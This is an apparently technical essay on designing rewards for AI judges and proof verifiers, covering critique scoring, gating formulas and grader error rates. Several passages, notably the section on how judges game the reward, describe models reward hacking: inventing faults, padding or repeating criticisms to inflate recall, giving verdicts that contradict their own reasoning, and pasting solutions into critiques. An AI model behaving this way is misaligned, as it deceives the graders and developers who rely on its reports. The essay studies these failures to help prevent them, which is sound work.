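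Counting quotations alone is a bad idea. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model trained on surface features, including its number of citations, mostly stopped committing to an answer. The share of responses in the required answer format fell from 90% to about 11%. The proposed remedies include a reward for correct answers and a rule that counts a citation only if it appears in a database of case law.

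### Faults that are hard to quote

A rule requiring a quotation for every claim would exclude three of the human expert's four points about the "Tips" advertisements. Only the hashtags can be quoted, because the other three points concern missing content and excess length. The critique from o3 found those three, so it would have had nothing to quote for them. The weaker critique from o3-mini could have quoted the emoji and the heading it praised, so a reward based on this rule would have favoured it.

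Most of these points can be checked in other ways. For an omission, the judge can quote the part of the prompt that asks for the missing item, and a program or grader can then search the response for it. RightDiff's judge already quotes the prompt, though it also has to quote the response. For length, a program can count the characters. RightDiff's instructions for the demonstrations are awkward here because they require a 20-word excerpt as evidence for every difference, even one in length.

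Tone is harder to check. In the example of the person who froze during a presentation, a judge could quote the sentence about the amygdala to show that response B is clinical. But a warm response can contain one clinical sentence, so a judge can usually find a quotation to support its verdict. A grader has to read the whole response to decide whether the quotation is typical. Some bugs are also hard to verify from one quotation. McAleese and colleagues note that a complex bug can be spread over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, but they did not investigate such bugs.

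A judge can also quote accurately and still draw a false conclusion, as in CriticGPT's invented bug. To guard against this, the judge could separate what it read from what it inferred. *GenProve* (2026) has a model link each sentence of its answer to source sentences and label the link as a quotation, a compression or an inference. If a judge labelled its claims this way, the grader could focus mostly on the inferences. The judge would need some reward for accurate labels, or it could avoid scrutiny by presenting its inferences as quotations.

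### Penalising invented faults

In November 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a method that targets invented faults directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, they trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, describes any problems and gives the proof a score. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to those with a fatal flaw.

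At first, the reward depended only on the format and on how close the verifier's score $s'$ was to the mathematicians' score $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because step 4 lacks a justification. A verifier that gave the proof 0.5 but flagged an error in step 2, which is fine, would earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues identified this as a serious weakness, since the verifier could predict scores correctly while making up the problems.

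They therefore had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses too, although the paper doesn't report how many. The mathematicians assessed whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score. The researchers used these ratings to train a grader, which they call a meta-verifier, and multiplied its rating into the reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

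The grader gives 0 if every reported problem is invalid and 0.5 if only some are. If all are valid, it gives 0.5 if the analysis contains inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't follow from the problems, and 1 otherwise. The rewards for the proof with the gap in step 4 would be as follows:

| Verifier's analysis | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the real gap, gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
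| Reports the real gap and an invented one, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented gap, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no problems, gives 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and the scores stayed as accurate. However, the researchers measured quality with the same grader that supplied the reward, so the verifier may have partly learned what this grader accepts. Mathematicians' ratings of a sample of the new analyses would be better evidence.

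As the last row of the table shows, the grader is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no problems, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only the score term penalises missed errors, and only when they change the score. A verifier that finds one of two fatal errors and gives the proof 0 therefore earns the full reward.

This works reasonably well for proofs, because a low score needs at least one valid problem to justify it. It would work less well for a judge that compares two responses. The judge could choose the right response and write only that it is better overall, without making a false statement, so the grader would have to require a reason.

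Checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, which let Shao and colleagues replace human labels in their last two rounds of training. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the grader checked each reported problem several times. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no valid problem emerged, it received a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

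They also used the grader to train the model that writes the proofs, which has to assess its own work. A correct proof earns up to 0.76 and an accurate self-assessment up to 0.24. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model describes the flaws correctly and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. This gives the model a fairly small incentive to admit its mistakes.

### Comparing reported errors with expert comments

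A grader that has an expert's comments can penalise a judge for inventing errors and for missing real ones. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a proof verifier for university-level mathematics this way in *AdvancedMathBench*. Experts with doctoral-level training commented on each proof, recording the first fatal error and any minor errors before it, because the first mistake is often not the fatal one.

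In one of their examples, the task is to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves with a given area. Step 9 of the proof contains a fatal error. It assumes that the only candidate for a minimum must be the minimum, without showing that a minimum exists. Step 5 has a small inconsistency about the direction of a vector. The grader compares the verifier's output with these comments and chooses one of four levels:

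- 1 if the verifier reports both errors and makes no significant false claim
- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses the minor one or adds a few minor false claims
- 0.5 if it rejects the proof but misses the fatal error, or if false claims obscure the real problem
- 0 if it accepts the proof

An error counts as found only if the verifier names the right step and gives essentially the same reason as the expert. The grader agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the task being fairly easy once the expert's comments are available. A drawback is that a real error the expert overlooked counts as a false claim if it comes before the fatal error.

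The team had about 2,000 expert annotations for training. They tested the verifier on 94 held-out proofs, scoring only whether it accepted or rejected each one. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on invalid proofs. Each row after the second adds something to the row above it.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
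|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict-only reward | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward based on expert comments | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| More annotations of difficult proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |

Rewarding the analysis helped the verifier reject invalid proofs, but the gain of 4.8 percentage points on a subset of 94 proofs amounts to fewer than five proofs. The test also doesn't show whether the verifier reported real errors, which the reward was meant to encourage.

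The last two rows may be more useful for preventing false accusations. Most of the difficult proofs contained errors, and training on more of them made the verifier reject many valid proofs too. Kong and colleagues then had models repair flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that had passed a check by strong models to the training data. The share of valid proofs that the verifier accepted rose by almost 25 percentage points. A judge that rarely sees a sound response in training may similarly learn to find fault with every response. The researchers also ran the final verifier eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did, which raised balanced F1 to 82.1.

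Strong models also make false criticisms, usually by exaggerating. On the full benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected valid proofs 95 times. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example treating a conventional omission or a choice of notation as a serious error. The details it criticised were often present in the proofs. A grader that checked only whether each reported problem existed would accept many of these criticisms, so it should also check whether the problem is serious enough to justify the verdict.

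### Why a penalty needs a coverage term

If a critique can lose credit for false claims but cannot gain any, the safest critique is an empty one. Suppose a comparison has four important points, and each false claim lowers the score by 0.25. The table compares this penalty alone with a reward that also gives credit for covering the important points.

| Critique | Points covered | False claims | Penalty alone | Coverage minus penalty |
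|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is better overall" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One safe point | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Three points and a mistake | 3 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Four points and five mistakes | 4 | 5 | −1.25 | −0.25 |

With the penalty alone, the empty critique ties for the best score. If these four critiques formed a GRPO group, the empty one would score 0.375 above the group average, so training would make empty critiques more likely. Adding the coverage term puts the empty critique 0.125 below the average, and the critique with three points and one mistake scores highest.

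The reward in the last column is

$$S = \frac{c}{n} - p f,$$

where $c$ is the number of important points covered, $n$ is the total number of important points, $f$ is the number of false claims and $p$ is the penalty for each. *RAG-RL* (2025) uses a reward of this form for citations in question answering, with credit for the share of correct citations found and a fixed deduction for each wrong one. True claims about unimportant matters earn and cost nothing, so a judge can still pad its critique with them.

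The size of the penalty determines how confident the judge should be before it makes a claim. Suppose a possible claim has a probability $q$ of covering a new important point and is otherwise false. Including it raises the expected reward if $q/n > p(1-q)$, or

$$q > \frac{pn}{1 + pn}.$$

When a pair has four important points, a penalty of 0.25 makes a claim worth including if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and a penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 80%. When a pair has one important point, a penalty of 0.25 gives a threshold of only 20%, which encourages guessing on the pairs where a single fault decides the comparison. Dividing the penalty by $n$ as well would keep the threshold the same for every pair.

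Giving a false claim zero credit discourages false claims less than deducting points does. RightDiff divides the total match score by the number of reference points, so omissions lower the reward. It also counts only as many of the judge's claims as there are reference points, starting from the top of the list. If the reference has four points and the judge has found three, guessing a fourth can't lower its reward. The limit does discourage long lists. The judge listed an average of 3.3 differences per pair with the limit and 8.1 without it.

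Some rewards favour reporting no faults even though they measure coverage. In *SOPO* (2026), a model that marks unsupported passages gets 1 for an empty list if the response has no fault, and otherwise the F1 of its marks against human ones. If a response has a 50% chance of containing a fault, and the model's marks would get an F1 of about 0.5 when it does, marking a passage has an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.5 for an empty list. This should be less of a problem for pairwise judges, provided every training pair has at least one point to find.

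Harsh penalties also require a reliable check. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which covers models that write and answer peer reviews, a single fabricated reference costs the whole output a penalty of 1. A program decides this by comparing the title and identifier of each reference with the model's search records, so mistakes should be rare. A language model that checks claims will make more of them. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a critique with one true claim has a 5% chance of an undeserved penalty, but a critique with six has a chance of about 26%:

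$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26.$$

The judge would then learn to write less, even if everything it wrote were true. Punishing misquotation severely therefore seems sensible, since a program can detect it and a judge can always avoid it by copying correctly. When a grader has to decide whether claims are true, a smaller deduction for each false claim is safer.

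## Combining the critique score with the verdict reward

After a grader scores a critique, the developer has to combine that score with the verdict reward. The formula determines how training treats mixed outputs, such as a correct verdict with a weak critique.

Let $V$ be 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Let $Q$ be the critique score, from 0 to 1, and let $\lambda$ be a weight the developer chooses.

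| Method | Formula |
|---|---|
| RationaleRM | $V \times Q$ |
| R-Align | $V \times Q$, where $Q$ can only be 0 or 1 |
| RM-NLHF | $V \times (1 + \lambda Q)$, where $Q$ can only be 0 or 1 |
| EnGRICH | $V \times (1 + \lambda Q)$ |
| DECERT | $(V + \lambda Q) / (1 + \lambda)$ |

All of these except DECERT's use gating, meaning a critique earns credit only if the verdict is also correct. DECERT gives a critique some credit either way, but it uses the total only to rank outputs and build pairs for DPO. Since $\lambda$ is below 1, every correct verdict ranks above every incorrect one. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH also give −1 to an output in an invalid format, so a judge can't avoid a difficult choice by leaving out the verdict.

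### One group of four outputs

Suppose a judge writes four outputs about the "Tips" advertisements. Two of them choose response B, which is correct, and their critiques score 0.8 and 0.2. The other two choose A, and their critiques score 0.9 and 0.1. The judge can score 0.9 on a critique and still reach the wrong verdict, for example by finding nearly all the faults on the human expert's list but then deciding that B's failure to mention playing in advance outweighs everything wrong with A.

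The table gives each output's advantage, which here is its reward minus the group average. The bonus has a weight of 0.5, as in EnGRICH, and the yes-or-no check passes critiques that score above 0.5. The last two rows use formulas without gating, for comparison.

| Reward | Correct, 0.8 | Correct, 0.2 | Wrong, 0.9 | Wrong, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
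| Multiplication | +0.55 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Credit only if both are right | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gated bonus | +0.775 | +0.475 | −0.625 | −0.625 |
| Bonus without gating | +0.65 | +0.35 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| Critique only | +0.30 | −0.30 | +0.40 | −0.40 |

Under multiplication, the correct verdict with the weak critique earns 0.2. The group average is 0.25, so training makes that output slightly less likely. If the other three verdicts were all wrong, though, the same output would have an advantage of +0.15. Training therefore reinforces almost any correct verdict from a judge that is usually wrong, but as the judge improves, its correct verdicts need better critiques to be reinforced.

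The main risk of multiplication is its heavy reliance on the critique score. If the reference leaves out the real reason and every critique scores 0, a correct verdict earns no more than an incorrect one, and the judge learns nothing from the label. R-Align's rule is stricter, because a single mistaken rejection by the grader makes a good output count as a failure. (R-Align trains with PPO, which compares each reward with a predicted reward, not a group average, so its row in the table is only an illustration.) Both formulas best suit a developer who trusts the grader and would accept somewhat lower accuracy to get better critiques.

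A gated bonus is safer when the critique score is noisy, because the judge always learns from the label. However, it does little to discourage weak critiques in groups that mix correct and incorrect verdicts. In this example, the correct verdict with the weak critique has an advantage of $0.5 - 0.05\lambda$, so training discourages it only if $\lambda$ exceeds 10. A bonus of ordinary size therefore discourages weak critiques mainly in groups where every verdict is correct.

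DECERT's ranking suits developers who want to prepare all their training data in advance. From the four outputs in the example, it would pair the correct verdict that scores 0.8 with the wrong one that scores 0.1 and leave out the other two. Any value of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 would give the same pair, because the same outputs would rank first and last.

These projects use different critique scores and training data as well as different formulas, so their results don't show which formula is best. A gated bonus seems like the best default, since most available graders make a fair number of mistakes.

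### The case for gating

Li and colleagues argue that rewarding good critiques with wrong verdicts can disconnect critiques from verdicts and encourage gaming. For RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues add that gating loses little, because they found that incorrect verdicts almost always came with incorrect critiques. If so, outputs like the wrong verdict that scored 0.9 are rare, and a high critique score for a wrong verdict is often a grading mistake.

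Wang and colleagues tested this by training a judge without gating. They report that it averaged 62.8% accuracy on seven test sets, compared with 64.8% for the gated judge. But the seven scores listed for the gated judge average 63.4%, so the real difference is probably about 0.6 percentage points. The judge without gating also did better on two of the sets, so these results are weak evidence that gating improves verdicts.

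The training curves are more persuasive. Early in training, the two judges' critiques agreed equally well with the human critiques on HelpSteer3. Later, agreement stalled or declined for the judge without gating, even though it could earn critique rewards on more of its outputs. This is somewhat surprising, and the paper doesn't establish the cause. One possibility is that critiques with wrong verdicts earned credit mostly through grading mistakes, and training then reinforced those critiques.

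The same team also tried dropping the label on pairs without human critiques and relying only on the reward predicted by MetaRM, their learned grader. With one base model, average accuracy was about the same as with the default method (55.8% versus 55.5%). With another, it fell from 63.6% to 61.4%, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%. Since the effect may vary this much between models, it seems unwise to drop the label when one is available.

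When a label is wrong, a gated reward gives credit only to critiques that come with the wrong verdict. A judge that chose correctly and explained its choice well would get no reward. This is another reason to remove doubtful labels, or at least to give less weight to critiques on pairs where annotators disagreed.

### When every verdict is correct

With a critique score, a group whose verdicts are all correct becomes the cleanest source of information about critiques, because nothing else separates the outputs. In EnGRICH, each advantage is then

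$$A_k = \lambda (Q_k - \bar{Q}),$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the group's average critique score. If four critiques score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their advantages are +0.15, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.15.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes this considerably. Suppose the scores are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, a difference that could easily be grading noise. The last critique gets an advantage of about +0.008 under EnGRICH, which doesn't divide, but would get +1.73 under RationaleRM, which does. That is slightly more than the +1.68 the best output in the mixed group would get under the same formula, even though that output combined a correct verdict with a much better critique than its neighbour's.

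Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels $\lambda$ in these groups, because $\lambda$ scales all the differences equally. RM-NLHF does this, so its weight on critiques matters only in groups with mixed verdicts. Lowering the weight to limit the influence of a grader that may be unreliable may therefore have less effect than a developer expects.

DECERT handles small differences with a threshold. For each pair of responses, Sun and colleagues sampled three outputs from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, then used them as follows:

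- If the verdicts were mixed, they paired the correct verdict with the best critique and the wrong verdict with the worst critique.
- If all the verdicts were correct, they paired the best critique with the worst, but only if the scores differed by more than 0.25.
- If all the verdicts were wrong, they discarded the outputs.

The judge was first trained to imitate the top-ranked outputs and then trained on the pairs with DPO. Since the outputs came from two models, some pairs may contain one critique from GPT-4o and one from Qwen. The judge could then learn GPT-4o's style along with its better reasons.

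Sun and colleagues tested what the all-correct pairs contributed by adding them to training that otherwise used only verdict labels. They measured order-consistent accuracy, the share of response pairs that the judge gets right in both orders. This accuracy rose for the judge based on Llama-3.1-8B from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench, a test set of difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

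Part of this gain might come from training on more pairs, but another experiment suggests that the ranking matters too. When the researchers combined soundness, coverage and decision support with an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean, order-consistent accuracy was 43.0% on RM-Bench and 40.6% on JudgeBench. The RM-Bench figure is lower than the 46.7% that the judge reached without any all-correct pairs. Ranking critiques badly can apparently be worse than not ranking them, although changing the average also affected which outputs were chosen from mixed groups.

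The exact threshold mattered less. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.25 increased order-consistent accuracy on RM-Bench from 51.9% to 52.9% and left JudgeBench at 42.6%. A higher threshold removes more of the doubtful pairs but also leaves less data.

### When every verdict is wrong

When every output in a group has the wrong verdict, gating gives them all a reward of 0, so the critique score has no effect. DECERT discards these groups, which loses the pairs that are hardest for the judge. EnGRICH instead tries to produce one correct output.

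The judge revises one of the eight failed critiques using the marked checklist, and the revision replaces the original if its verdict is correct. With a critique score of 0.6, the revision earns $1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.3$. The group average becomes about 0.16, so the advantage is about +1.14 for the revision and about −0.16 for each of the seven remaining failures.

Li and colleagues withhold the label from the judge so that it can't just switch its verdict and write a justification. They also instruct it to check every checklist point against the responses, and not to infer the verdict from the marks alone. But the judge receives a revision request only when all eight verdicts were wrong, so a judge that detected this pattern could always switch. Training doesn't directly teach that habit, because it uses the revision as an answer to the ordinary prompt, which contains no checklist.

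A more serious problem is that an accepted revision needs only a valid format and a correct verdict, even if its critique score doesn't improve. A confused judge may switch its verdict and be right by luck. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a successful revision doesn't guarantee better evidence. They also don't assume that a guided revision succeeds more often than a ninth ordinary attempt would, which would be useful to test. A simple safeguard would be to accept a revision only if its critique also scores higher than the original critique.

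The revisions have less direct influence than their advantages suggest, because EnGRICH uses a different update rule for them. With the published settings, a revision counts for about a twelfth as much as an ordinary output with the same advantage. Most of the immediate effect therefore comes from making the seven failures less likely. A successful revision doesn't directly raise the checklist writer's reward, which depends only on the original eight critiques. If it did, the checklist writer might learn to hint at the answer in the checklist.

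Li and colleagues also trained a judge based on Gemma3-12B without the revisions. The share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques was 19.9%, compared with 17.1% for the full method. Accuracy was about four points lower on RewardBench 2 but differed by about a point or less on the other six test sets. The revisions seem to help somewhat, mostly on RewardBench 2.

### How judges game the reward

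Rewarding only the critique does not train the judge to make its verdict follow from what it wrote. When Wang and colleagues tried this for RationaleRM, the judge gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. The four-output example shows why this can happen. The largest advantage goes to an output with a wrong verdict, and reversing any of the four verdicts would leave all the rewards unchanged.

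Gating makes the reward depend on the verdict again, but it doesn't require the critique to support the verdict. Suppose a judge lists several real faults in both responses, argues that A is better, and then chooses B because B is longer. If B is correct and the faults match the reference, the output can still earn a high reward. DECERT's decision-support score addresses this problem directly, and R-Align's grader might also detect the mismatch, but a reward that only counts matching faults probably won't.

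Gating also doesn't guarantee that accuracy will improve. Any single correct verdict earns more than any single wrong one, but a judge can raise its average reward by improving its critiques while its verdicts get worse. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and its critiques average 0.4 when it is right. Another is right 70% of the time, with critiques that average 0.9. The average rewards are as follows:

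| Reward | 80% correct, critiques at 0.4 | 70% correct, critiques at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Gated bonus, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Gated bonus, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Multiplication | 0.32 | 0.63 |

If the critique score multiplies the verdict reward, a judge that guessed every verdict would earn 0.45 if its critiques scored 0.9 whenever it guessed correctly, which is more than the 0.32 earned by the judge that is right 80% of the time. A smaller bonus weakens the incentive to give up accuracy for higher critique scores. A developer might accept some loss of accuracy if the higher scores reflect real improvement, but if the judge has found a way to fool the grader, both its verdicts and its critiques get worse.

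Something like this happened during the development of RM-NLHF, when the judge learned to raise recall by listing too many points and to raise F1 by repeating the same criticism. According to the paper's appendix on reward hacking (gaming a reward without doing the intended task better), the repetition appeared late in long training runs. The judge's outputs became excessively long, and its critique reward rose implausibly while its verdict reward fell, even though the paper's standard formula gates the critique reward.

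The researchers' repetition check blocks that trick. A judge could still make the same point several times in different words, which is harder for a grader to detect, so the developer has to keep looking for new tricks during training.

The combined reward is a poor guide on its own, since it can rise while accuracy falls. It makes sense to record the verdict reward and the critique score separately, and to watch for a few other changes:

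- Critiques get longer without making more distinct points, which suggests repetition.
- The number of claims rises while the share that match the reference, or pass a check against the responses, falls. This suggests padding. If the number instead drops towards zero, the penalty for false claims may be too harsh.
- The critique score rises while verdict accuracy on held-out pairs falls.
- More critiques favour one response and then choose the other.
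- More claims become too vague to check, such as "B is more correct" without an example.

The flaw labels from RationaleRM's analysis cover several of these signs, including contradictions, conclusions that don't follow, and claims that nothing in the responses could confirm or refute. A developer could apply the same labels to a few hundred critiques at regular intervals, which would take much less work than labelling every training output.

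The critique score is worth recording even when it isn't part of the reward. During RationaleRM's verdict-only training, it fell steadily and ended about 24% below the score of the judge trained on both signals, a decline that didn't show up in the verdict reward. Since RM-NLHF's problems appeared only late in training, it also seems wise to save earlier versions of the judge and choose among them using held-out pairs, with people reading at least some of the critiques.

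## Choosing the grader: error rates and cost

Every reward that includes a critique score depends on a grader that makes mistakes. Before training, a developer can estimate the grader's error rate by having people label a sample of critiques and comparing their labels with the grader's. Labeling a few hundred critiques costs little compared with a training run that rewards the wrong thing.

### How to audit a grader

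The sample should come from the judge the developer is about to train, since other judges make different mistakes. If the reward uses gating, only critiques with correct verdicts matter. Ideally, two people label each critique as sound or flawed without seeing the grader's answer, then settle their disagreements. If they often disagree at first, no grader is likely to match their final labels closely.

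Overall accuracy isn't enough to choose a grader. Suppose people find 140 of 200 critiques sound and 60 flawed, and two graders then check all 200.

| Grader | Sound critiques rejected | Flawed critiques approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 of 140 (6%) | 28 of 60 (47%) | 82% |
| Strict | 32 of 140 (23%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 82% |

If approval earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the average reward for a sound critique exceeds the average for a flawed one by

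$$(1 - \text{false rejection rate}) - \text{false approval rate}.$$

This gap is 0.48 for the lenient grader and 0.70 for the strict one, so the strict grader gives the judge a clearer signal. A grader that approved everything would be 70% accurate on this sample, but its gap would be zero, so it would give the judge no signal.

The gap is only an average, and it matters which critiques the grader gets wrong. Random mistakes mostly slow training down, but if the lenient grader's 28 false approvals are mostly long critiques, the judge will learn to write long critiques. The developer should read the mistakes and look for patterns in length, vagueness, subject and which response the critique favours. It also helps to add some critiques designed to fool the grader, such as a weak one that repeats its only good point five times.

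A sample of 200 critiques gives an estimate of overall accuracy to within about five percentage points, but the false approval rate is based on only the 60 flawed ones. If the grader approved 10 of those 60, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 28%. Including extra flawed critiques narrows this range, though the developer then has to reweight the results to estimate overall accuracy. The developer also needs to repeat the audit during training, because the judge's critiques change.

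### Published error rates

Wang and colleagues tried three graders on RM-NLHF's 49 hand-labelled critiques. Each grader either assessed the critique directly or compared it with the human critique, using all points or only the core arguments. The table shows how often each grader agreed with the labels.

| Grader | No reference | F1 on all points | F1 on core arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 92% |
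| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 76% | 73% |

GPT-5 mini scored 86%, but with so few critiques its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. Gemini got three more critiques right than GPT-5 mini on core arguments, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of giving GPT-5 mini the human critique as a reference is much clearer, since it got 42 critiques right with the reference and 24 without it.

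GPT-4o mini's 27% without the reference is well below the roughly 50% that random guessing would give. One possible explanation is that only 13 of the 49 critiques were correct. A grader that approved everything would then score 27%, and one that rejected everything would score 73%. GPT-4o mini scored 27% without the reference and 73% with it, so the reference may have made it stricter without making it much better at telling good critiques from bad. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report false approvals and false rejections separately. If it is right, GPT-5 mini's 86% is only six critiques better than rejecting everything.

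Gemini got the highest score in the test, 94%, when measuring recall on all points. Wang and colleagues still chose F1 on core arguments, partly because the judge had learned to game recall. An audit of ordinary critiques can't show how well a grader will assess critiques from a judge trained to maximize that grader's scores.

*CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark by Lan, Zhang and colleagues, had already found that references help graders. People rated critiques of single responses, and models rated the same critiques with and without a reference. The table gives the rank correlation between the model and human ratings, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

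| Grader | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 39.0 | 22.4 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 36.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.3 | 16.4 |

People averaged 79.0. GPT-4-turbo came closer to the human level on critiques that compare two responses, scoring 70.3 to people's 76.6. GPT-3.5-turbo gained almost nothing from the reference, so a grader apparently needs some ability of its own to use one. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than any of these, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to their performance.

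Reliability also varied by subject. Averaged over all the models Lan and colleagues tested, the correlation was 23 for mathematics and code but only 3 for tasks such as translation, summarising and general chat, even with references. Auditing a grader on code therefore doesn't show that it can grade critiques of these other tasks.

People produced this benchmark's references by revising GPT-4's drafts, and *CriticEval* acknowledges that the drafts still influenced the final versions in open-ended tasks. GPT-4-turbo may have done well partly because the references resembled what it would have written.

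Gemini 3 Pro's F1 of 0.90 in R-Align's human check of 53 Qwen3-14B critiques sounds like 90% accuracy, but F1 has a different baseline. By Gemini's own grading, about 60% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with sound critiques. If approval is the positive class, a grader that approved everything would have an F1 of about

$$\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 1}{0.6 + 1} = 0.75.$$

An F1 of 0.90 is still clearly better than that. But Lai and colleagues give only this number, so a developer can't tell whether Gemini's mistakes are mostly false approvals or false rejections.

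Human labels contain mistakes too. In Sun and colleagues' work on MetaCritique, people who checked individual claims scored 86.0%, slightly below GPT-4's 88.0%. An audit that relies on one person's labels may therefore count that person's mistakes as the grader's.

### Why agreement between graders is not accuracy

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often compare graders with each other instead. For RationaleRM, Wang and colleagues scored several models' critiques with both Qwen-Plus, a weaker grader, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger one that reasons before it answers. The scores were almost identical, with an R² of 0.983 (1 would be a perfect fit) and a typical difference of 0.006. The researchers conclude that matching reasons is simple enough for a weaker model.

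This is good evidence that either grader can rank judges on a benchmark. It is weaker evidence about training, because each score is an average over many critiques. Two graders could both give a judge an average of 0.40 while scoring its individual critiques differently. Those individual scores matter in training because GRPO compares several critiques of the same pair. The training runs also used a smaller model, Qwen3-Turbo, which was not part of this comparison.

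Even perfect agreement on every critique would not prove that the graders are right. Suppose two graders each make mistakes on 20% of critiques. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

If two graders are each wrong 20% of the time but agree 98% of the time, they must make almost all their mistakes on the same critiques. Models trained on similar data may well share mistakes like this, for example by accepting a confident but vague reason.

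R-Align also used agreement to choose its training grader. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to call throughout training, so Lai and colleagues looked for an open model that gave similar grades. The figures are F1 scores, with Gemini's grades as the reference.

| Open grader | RewardBench 2 | HelpSteer3 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4 | 76.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
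| Qwen3-32B | 86.5 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.7 | 83.5 | 84.3 |

The chosen grader was GPT-OSS-120B. As a judge, this model often gave flawed reasons, but comparing two critiques is easier than finding the faults from scratch. Larger models are not always better, since Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-14B on all three datasets.

These figures leave a wide range for GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy against people. If we treat them loosely as rates of agreement, with Gemini matching people 90% of the time and GPT-OSS matching Gemini 84% of the time, then GPT-OSS could match people anywhere from 74% to 94% of the time. It would be 74% if GPT-OSS disagrees with Gemini only where Gemini is right, and 94% if it corrects all of Gemini's mistakes. Comparing GPT-OSS directly with the 53 human labels would have narrowed this range at almost no cost.

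EnGRICH has the same gap. Li and colleagues tested the model that checks critiques against checklists on 200 questions, but they scored it against labels from GPT-5.5. They found that the checker improved only slightly with more human critiques, and they suggest that an untrained base model might be good enough. Using one would simplify the method, but it should first be tested against a small sample of human labels.

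### Letting tests replace the grader's opinion

For code, a developer can score a critique by its effect on a revision. The critic critiques a faulty program, a second model revises the program using the critique, and the developer runs tests on the revised program. The critique is rewarded if the program passes. Researchers have trained code critics this way without any human critiques. The editing experiments with RM-NLHF and EnGRICH evaluated critiques in a similar way after training.

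Grading a critique by the revision it leads to works when tests or known answers can show whether the revision is correct. This method rewards critiques that are specific enough to act on. A critique that is wrong about the bug usually gets no credit, because the reviser fixes the wrong thing. Lan and colleagues provide some evidence that revisions can separate good feedback from bad. On mathematics and code, the models they tested corrected 14% of responses on average with no feedback, 13% with feedback the models wrote themselves and 44% with feedback that people had checked and revised.

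However, part of that large gain may come from leaked answers. For these subjects, GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the feedback. A critique that contains the corrected code will pass the tests even if it doesn't explain the error. A judge trained on this reward could learn to solve the problem and paste in the solution. The developer could forbid code in critiques or limit the length of critiques, but neither rule would stop every leak.

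The reward also depends on the reviser. With the same human-checked feedback, InternLM2-20B corrected 50.5% of responses and Llama 2 70B corrected 42.3%. A very strong reviser may fix the program regardless of the critique, so the fairest measure of a critique is how much it improves the result over revising without one.

A single revision is also a noisy measure of a critique's quality. Suppose a reviser succeeds 30% of the time with an empty critique and 60% of the time with a good one. If each critique gets one attempt, the good critique scores higher 42% of the time, the empty one scores higher 12% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. Several attempts per critique would give a more reliable ranking but take more computation.

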